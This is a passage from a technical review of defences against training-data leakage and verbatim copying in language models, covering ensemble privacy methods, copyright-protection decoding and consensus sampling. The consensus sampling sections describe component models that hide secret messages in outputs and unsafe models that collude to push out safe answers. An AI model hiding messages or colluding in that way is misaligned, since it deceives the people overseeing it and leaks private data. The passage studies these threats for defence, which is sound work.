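This is surprising, because at $2^{-32}$ the system picks almost at random whenever the models disagree. In a separate test with shared sampling, none of the models voted for the right token at 70 percent of the disputed positions, so noise could not lower accuracy there. At the other 30 percent, the majority was right only about half the time. Noise lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points where the majority was right and raised it by 32 where the majority was wrong, so these effects nearly cancelled.

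In ordinary prose, many disputed tokens are matters of style, and one choice is about as good as another. The hospital couldn't count on this, because a disputed token might be the name of a drug. If 120 of the models predict the right drug and eight predict a wrong one, a random choice between the two is much worse than a majority vote. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest how large the loss of accuracy can be. Accuracy at labelling film reviews as positive or negative fell from 85.1 percent without noise to 69.1 percent at $2^{-32}$.

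Generating text with 128 models at once took 29.7 milliseconds per token, five times as long as the 5.9 milliseconds with one model. The privacy calculations took less than one percent of that time.

### A comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED on the same articles. They set both methods so that an attacker could guess membership correctly at most 73.1 percent of the time over the whole output. They measured each method's improvement over the public model as a share of the improvement from the same kind of ensemble without privacy protection.

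PMixED's result depends on how its budget converts into ε, so they tried a strict conversion and a generous one.

| Planned output | PAC-private generation | PMixED, generous | PMixED, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 98% | 56% | 33% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98% | 37% | 23% |
| 10,000 tokens | 98% | 19% | 9% |
| 100,000 tokens | 98% | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 98% | 3% | 1% |

With a million tokens planned, PMixED selected no private model for 85 percent of tokens under the generous conversion and 98 percent under the strict one, so the public model alone generated those tokens.

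The small collection put PMixED at a disadvantage. Its developers used 80 separate subsets, but splitting 2,048 articles that way would leave about 26 in each, so Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani allowed at most 32 subsets. PMixED did best with 32 at every length in the table, which suggests that it might benefit from more subsets on a larger collection. They didn't test AdaPMixED, which was designed for long outputs. The comparison also used only one small model, one dataset and one random assignment of articles to subsets.

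### Why equal bounds are not equal guarantees

The two methods had the same limit on how well an attacker could guess on average, but their guarantees rest on different assumptions. PMixED's worst-case guarantee holds for any dataset, even against an attacker who knows every record outside one of the sets. The PAC guarantee assumes that the dataset was drawn at random from a known list of possibilities, and that the attacker has no other information about which one it is.

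The hospital can make the first assumption true by drawing the subset itself, but it has less control over the second. Suppose an attacker knows the 128 subsets and finds out whether some other patients' notes are in the secret one. Each fact rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so ten facts would usually leave only one. The attacker would then know for certain whether Ana's note is in it, without querying the service. Under differential privacy, knowing about the other patients would not let the attacker work this out.

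Mutual information is also an average, so a small total can include a rare but serious leak. A total of 0.00023 nats would allow a system to reveal outright, once in about 3,000 runs, whether Ana's note was in the subset. The next table uses the stricter measure, comparing the true-positive rate each guarantee allows at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, with δ = 0.00001.

| Limit on average guessing | Guarantee | Highest true-positive rate allowed |
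|---|---|---|
| 51.08% | 0.00023 nats | 0.29% |
| 51.08% | ε = 0.04 | 0.11% |
| 73.1% | 0.111 nats | 29% |
| 73.1% | ε = 1 | 0.27% |

The comparison with PMixED used the 73.1 percent limit, where the information bound would allow an attacker to identify about a hundred times as many members as differential privacy would. These figures are upper bounds, and the measured leakage was well below what the budget allowed, but PMixED still had to meet a much stronger guarantee. At the 51.08 percent limit, the gap between the two guarantees is far smaller.

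### Hidden membership and visible text

A method can hide a record's presence and still let its text appear in replies, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani showed with their canaries. The reverse is also possible.

The models didn't memorize the canaries, and none voted for a canary even when the training text contained 64 copies of it. The researchers therefore made the 64 models whose subsets contained a canary vote for it whenever the prompt reached the point where it should appear. Each trial released one token, which an attacker used to guess whether the secret model's subset contained the canary.

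The attacker's advantage was how often the canary appeared when the secret model had it, minus how often it appeared when the model did not. Without noise, the advantage was 100 percentage points. At $2^{-4}$ it was between 26 and 28 points, close to the 28 that the noise rule predicts for an even split. At $2^{-16}$ it was indistinguishable from zero.

But at $2^{-16}$, the system still released the canary in 49 to 51 percent of trials when the secret model had it, and in about 51 percent when the model did not. Without noise, the canary would have appeared every time in the first case and never in the second, which also averages to 50 percent. The noise removed the link between the canary's appearance and the secret subset, but did not make the canary appear less often overall.

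Releasing a long passage would be harder than releasing one token. If a sentence contained ten tokens on which the models split evenly between two options, the system would produce the whole sentence only about once in a thousand attempts. The public model's list of 200 tokens also blocks some text. Canaries made of unusual words were never on the list, so the system couldn't release them, and a rare surname might be blocked for the same reason.

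An attacker who sees the canary even once can also infer that it was somewhere in the full collection. If it had been in none of the 128 subsets, no model would have voted for it, and the system would never have released it. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover this inference, because it assumes that the attacker already knows the full collection. It hides only which half of the collection the secret model used. For Ana, being in the hospital's collection at all may be the sensitive fact, and a distinctive phrase from her note could reveal it.

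She is less protected if she has many notes and the hospital assigns each one to subsets separately. With ten notes, there is an 88 percent chance that every model of the 128 trained on at least one of them. If they all learned which drug she takes, the vote would be unanimous and the system would release the drug's name with no noise. The hospital could prevent this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record.

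SubMix had the opposite result in a test by Ginart and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that each contained a different secret number, two to five digits long. When they prompted an ordinary fine-tuned model with the start of the sentence, at least 90 percent of the numbers it produced were secrets from the fine-tuning data. SubMix prevented this at a privacy loss of 100, a value so high that the formal guarantee is meaningless. The two copies in each part had memorized different numbers, so their predictions differed sharply, and SubMix relied on the public model, which had not been trained on any of the numbers.

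## Agreement between models as a guard against verbatim copying

Some defences try to stop a model from repeating its training text, but not to hide which texts it trained on. Most come from research on copyright, where leaking a fact does little harm compared with copying a page. They rely on agreement between models, because a model that wasn't trained on a work is extremely unlikely to write a long passage from it.

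### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition. For each protected work *C*, they compare the model *p* with a "safe" model that trained without access to *C*. The model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

$$p(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

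With *k* = 3, no output can be more than eight times as likely as it would be from the safe model. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the texts that closely resemble *C*. If the safe model has a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of writing a certain page, the limit raises that to at most 8 in 10⁶⁰, which is still negligible.

The definition allows any copying that the safe model would do too, such as repeating a page that the user pasted into the prompt.

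Although the formula resembles differential privacy, Vyas and colleagues state that it doesn't address privacy. Copyright protects only the wording of a text, but revealing a diagnosis violates a patient's privacy however the model words it, and a few bits of information can be enough. For example, a reply that Ana takes methotrexate reveals private information without copying the wording of her note.

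### Taking the smaller of two probabilities

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If each work is in only one half, the other half's model is safe for that work. They combine the two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, by taking the smaller probability for each output and rescaling:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

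where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a separate model on each half of its notes, and only the first half contains Ana's. The first model has memorized that the next word in her note is "methotrexate".

| Next word | Model with Ana's note | Model without it | Smaller value | Released probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| methotrexate | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
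| prednisone | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| azathioprine | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The smaller values add up to 0.12, so the released probability of the memorized word is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. This is far below the other model's 0.90 and below the 0.46 that averaging would give, but it is more than eight times the safe model's 0.02.

That factor is 1/*Z*, and the guarantee for a prompt is $k = \log_2(1/Z)$, here about 3.1 bits. If the two models agree completely, *Z* is 1 and *k* is 0. As they disagree more, *Z* shrinks and *k* grows, which weakens the guarantee. The operator adds no noise, so only the models' agreement limits *k*.

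A variant multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root before rescaling. It would release "methotrexate" with probability 0.30. Its guarantee limits only an average over outputs.

Vyas and colleagues tested these ideas on a small scale. They added many copies of two pictures to a collection of small photographs and put the copies of each picture in a different half. A related method drew images from a model trained on the whole collection and rejected those that were far less probable under a model trained on either half. It rejected 3.5 percent of images, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. For text, they combined two language models with 350 million parameters. The average *k* was 0.23 bits per token, and the combination predicted text slightly better than either model alone, but they didn't test whether it repeated memorized passages.

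#### Why small factors add up

Applying the rule to each token separately gives much weaker protection than applying it to whole passages. Suppose the model with Ana's note gives each successive word of the note a probability of 0.99, and the other model, given the same preceding words, gives it 0.30. If both models put their remaining probability on the same alternative, the smaller values are 0.30 for Ana's word and 0.01 for the alternative. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give Ana's word a released probability of 0.97.

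The safe model would write 50 such words in a row about once in 10²⁶ attempts, while the combined model would do so about once in five. The difference between the models is only 1.7 bits per word, but it adds up to about 85 bits over 50 words.

Comparing the models on the whole passage would avoid this, because the safe model gives that passage a tiny probability. But no program can add up the smaller of the models' probabilities over every possible passage. Rejecting candidates until one is accepted gives the same result without the sum, but may take an enormous number of attempts when the models rarely agree.

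### CP-Fuse and the text so far

CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, introduced, still works token by token but takes the earlier tokens into account. It computes the next token's probability from a weighted sum of the two models' log-probabilities:

$$\log p(y_t) = \alpha_t \log p^{(1)}(y_t) + \beta_t \log p^{(2)}(y_t) + \gamma_t$$

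Here $\gamma_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At every token, CP-Fuse searches a grid of weights for the pair that keeps the text as a whole close to both models. If the text so far is much more probable under one model, the weight shifts to the other. In the example above, three words of Ana's note are 36 times as probable under the first model, so CP-Fuse would shift weight to the second, under which the alternative word is more probable.

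Abad and colleagues tested this on models that had thoroughly memorized their data. They divided each dataset into two halves of 3,000 examples and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on each half for 50 passes. They prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples. The table shows the average length of exact copies, in characters, among the worst 5 percent of outputs. Each range covers the two halves.

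| | Python programs | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, on text it trained on | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| One model, on the other half's text | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |
| Square-root rule at each token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| Filter that blocks exact copies | 157–165 | 99–111 | 59–64 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |

CP-Fuse made the copied passages 20 to 48 times shorter. On stories, it copied barely more than a model that had never seen the text. On programs, its copies were about one and a half times as long as that model's. The filter also shortened exact matches, but a plagiarism detector still gave the filtered programs scores of 0.96 or more out of 1, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse.

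*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lists the same figures for the square-root rule, but with programs and abstracts swapped. One version must have them reversed, but CP-Fuse copied much less on both tasks.

CP-Fuse reduced copying with little loss of quality. It solved 47 percent of one set of programming problems, compared with 42 and 43 percent for the single models, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. However, fluency was only about 2.2 on a five-point scale, so matching the single models was a low standard. Giving the attacker a longer opening from a memorized story didn't noticeably lengthen the exact copies.

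Both models in each pair started from the same pre-trained model, so the experiment covers only text from fine-tuning.

#### A newer test

Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) independently tested CP-Fuse in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 texts for 50 passes and measured how often it reproduced a text exactly.

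| | Stories | Mathematics abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.35% | 93.55% |
| CP-Fuse-mix | 49.15% | 47.10% |
| CP-Fuse-half | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| TokenSwap | 0.10% | 1.80% |

The names of the two CP-Fuse versions suggest that only one used cleanly separated halves. If so, the results show how much the method depends on that separation. Prashant and colleagues consider it impractical to require several models trained on separate datasets.

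Their own method, TokenSwap, needs no separation. It takes the probabilities of common grammatical words, such as "the" and "in", from a very small model that has memorized little. A long memorized passage contains many such words, so the small model's probabilities can interrupt it at many points. TokenSwap would be less effective against copying a short phrase, such as a name and a diagnosis, which may contain no grammatical words.

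### When a work is in both halves

If both of the hospital's models had memorized Ana's note, each could give "methotrexate" a probability of 0.90. The smaller of the two values would then be 0.90, and the smaller values for all other words could total at most 0.10, so the released probability after rescaling would be at least 0.90. If the models disagreed completely about the remaining words, the released probability would be 1, and combining the models would make copying more likely.

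Vyas and colleagues deal with repeated works by dividing the data into more parts. If a work appears in at most *m* records, *m* + 1 parts guarantee that at least one part doesn't contain it. Using the smallest probability that any of the models assigns to each output restores the protection, although each model has less data and the distributions of all the models must now overlap. Five copies of Ana's note would require six models, or only two if all five copies were kept in one part.

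Finding the copies is harder, because automatic searches can miss near-duplicates. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) says a reliable split would need a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item contains original expression from any given work. Quotations, parodies and licensed adaptations all count as containing that expression. Cohen considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for pre-training data.

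#### A safe model from outside the data

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) avoids the split by using a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method follows a stronger "risky" model as closely as it can within a budget that limits divergence from the safe model. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the rest carries over. The starting budget is smaller when parts of the prompt are suspiciously predictable under the risky model, since the prompt may be the opening of a memorized book.

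In tests of six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long when a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters ran alongside a risky model of 70 billion.

The main version limits an average divergence, so it still allows rare copying. Suppose the safe model would write a 50-token passage with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or three bits per token. A total budget of 15 bits allows a model that writes the passage about one time in ten, and a budget of 150 bits allows one that always writes it. A budget that grows with the length of the reply can easily reach 150 bits. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) found that anchored decoding leaked only where its budget was too large to guarantee anything.

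That paper proposes choosing among several drafts from the safe model instead. Whatever rule the operator uses to pick one of 16 drafts, no text can be more than 16 times as likely as it would be from the safe model alone. This gives *k* = 4 for a reply of any length. But the method never runs the risky model, so the hospital would gain nothing from having trained one on its notes.

### Cohen's objection

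Cohen proved that near access-freeness doesn't rule out verbatim copying. One proof needs a single prompt, and the other uses many.

The first example is a training procedure that stores every text under a description of its ideas and returns the text when a prompt matches the description. Ana's note is in one half of the data. Given a description of her case, the model trained on that half assigns her note probability 1 and every other text probability 0. The other model might assign the note a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each text gives 10⁻⁶⁰ for the note and zero for every other text, so rescaling raises the note's probability to 1.

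This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because their *k* depends on the prompt. For this prompt, *k* is about 199 bits, which is large enough to allow copying with certainty. An operator who reports a small average *k* could easily miss such a prompt.

The second proof keeps *k* fixed and small for every prompt, but *k* limits each reply separately. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a coin flip. With *k* = 0.1, the private model can give the right answer 53.6 percent of the time. If an attacker asks about 1,900 times for the same binary digit of the training data, the majority answer will be right 99.9 percent of the time. Repeating this for every digit recovers the whole dataset, and a smaller *k* only increases the number of questions needed.

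Both proofs use training procedures designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. Real models don't store texts under descriptions, but an overfitted model can come close to the first case when a prompt makes one continuation almost certain. Cohen also reviews an attack called VA3, which repeatedly prompted protected image generators until they reproduced a chosen work. This attack is good evidence that the weakness matters in practice, although VA3 was tested on a version of the defence that differed from the original.

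Cohen shows that differential privacy, combined with a golden dataset, limits copying even when a user asks many questions. But the bound is loose. With ε = 5 and 200,000 protected works, it allows a risk about 30 million times the chance that the same user would copy a work by accident with a model trained without it.

### Consensus sampling

Agreement can also protect against component models that are faulty or malicious. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, were concerned with dangers that nobody can see in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method uses *k* models (here a count, not a number of bits) and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without needing to know which:

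1. Pick a model at random and let it write a complete candidate reply *y*.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models would write *y*.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the reply with that probability.
4. If the reply fails, start again. After *R* failures, abstain, which means giving no answer.

In symbols, with the probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, the chance of accepting *y* is

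$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

If *s* is 1, the accepted replies follow the same distribution as the rule that takes the smallest probability.

Suppose the hospital has three models and sets *s* to 2. Only one model was trained on Ana's note. It would write a certain passage from the note with probability 0.01, and each of the others would write it with probability 10⁻³⁰. If the passage comes up as a candidate, the method accepts it with probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. All three models would write a stock phrase with about the same probability, so the method nearly always accepts it.

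Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the operator doesn't have to write the definition down.

#### The price of abstaining

How often the method answers depends on the overlap between the safe models. This overlap is the sum, over all possible replies, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives the reply. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, each round has at least a 10 percent chance of producing an accepted reply. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is then at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35 percent for 10 rounds and just under 1 percent for 44. But going from 10 to 44 rounds also raises the risk bound from 10 to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

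An overlap of 0.2 is plausible for a yes-or-no question but very high for a page of text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as replies get longer. They suggest training models to stay close to a common reference model, but mostly leave this to future work.

The main test used images from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid an invented 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials for any *R* from 1 to 4. It abstained in 37 percent of trials with *R* = 1 and in none with *R* = 4. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The test was also easy,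 because the third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and so stood out sharply from the others.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output. If all *R* candidates fail, the algorithm keeps up to *s* of those that came closest to acceptance. It scores each one by adding the *n* − *s* largest probabilities that the models assign to it, where *n* is the number of models, and releases the candidate with the highest score.

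The paper compares the two methods in simulations, counting an answer as safe if a safe model wrote it. The figures below are averages over many settings. In the second row, the unsafe models collude by giving safe answers low probabilities.

| | Consensus sampling: abstained | Answer from a safe model | Reliable version: abstained | Answer from a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 71.8% | 20.4% | 0% | 82.9% |
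| Unsafe models collude | 83.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 67.9% |

The new method gives many more safe answers, but also more unsafe ones. In the first row, answers from unsafe models make up the remaining 7.8 percent of cases for the original method and 17.1 percent for the new one. With collusion, they make up 15.6 and 32.1 percent. Which method is better depends on the harm an unsafe answer could do. A doctor may prefer an uncertain answer to none, but abstaining is much safer if an unsafe answer could reveal Ana's note.

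The proof of safety is also less reassuring than it looks. The bound on the new method's risk is the original bound plus an extra term,

$$(1-Z)^R \cdot \rho$$

where $(1-Z)^R$ is the chance that all *R* candidates fail and ρ is the chance that the reply then chosen is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large *R*. But the original method abstains exactly when all the candidates fail, which happened in 72 percent of the paper's own simulations.

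The last step also handles memorized text badly. If a passage from Ana's note is among the candidates kept, the model that memorized it gives it a very high probability, which makes the passage more likely to be chosen.

### Conditions for protecting a secret

Neither paper on consensus sampling measures leakage of private data. Kalai and colleagues planted secrets in one source's output, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated its unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The risk bound covers a real secret only if at least *s* of the models are very unlikely to reveal it in response to the given prompt.

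A split ensemble can meet this condition. If only one of three models has Ana's note, the other two are safe with respect to it. A shared-data ensemble cannot meet it, because if all three models have the same system prompt, even the safest might reveal it half the time, and *R* times one half is no limit. The same is true of a book that all three memorized in pre-training.

The secret must also be hard to guess. If the two safe models name methotrexate 5 percent of the time, then with *R* = 10 the bound allows the service to name it up to 50 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues saw this limit in a test with random binary strings. Safe sources produced a one-digit secret about half the time, so the method did little to suppress it. Longer secrets were rarer in safe output, and the method suppressed them more strongly.

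Repeated questions weaken the bound further. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can add at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of information to each reply, because they affect only which of *R* safe candidates the user sees, or whether the method abstains. With *R* = 10, that is about 3.5 bits. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so the bound does not rule out a model leaking a memorized PIN over four replies.
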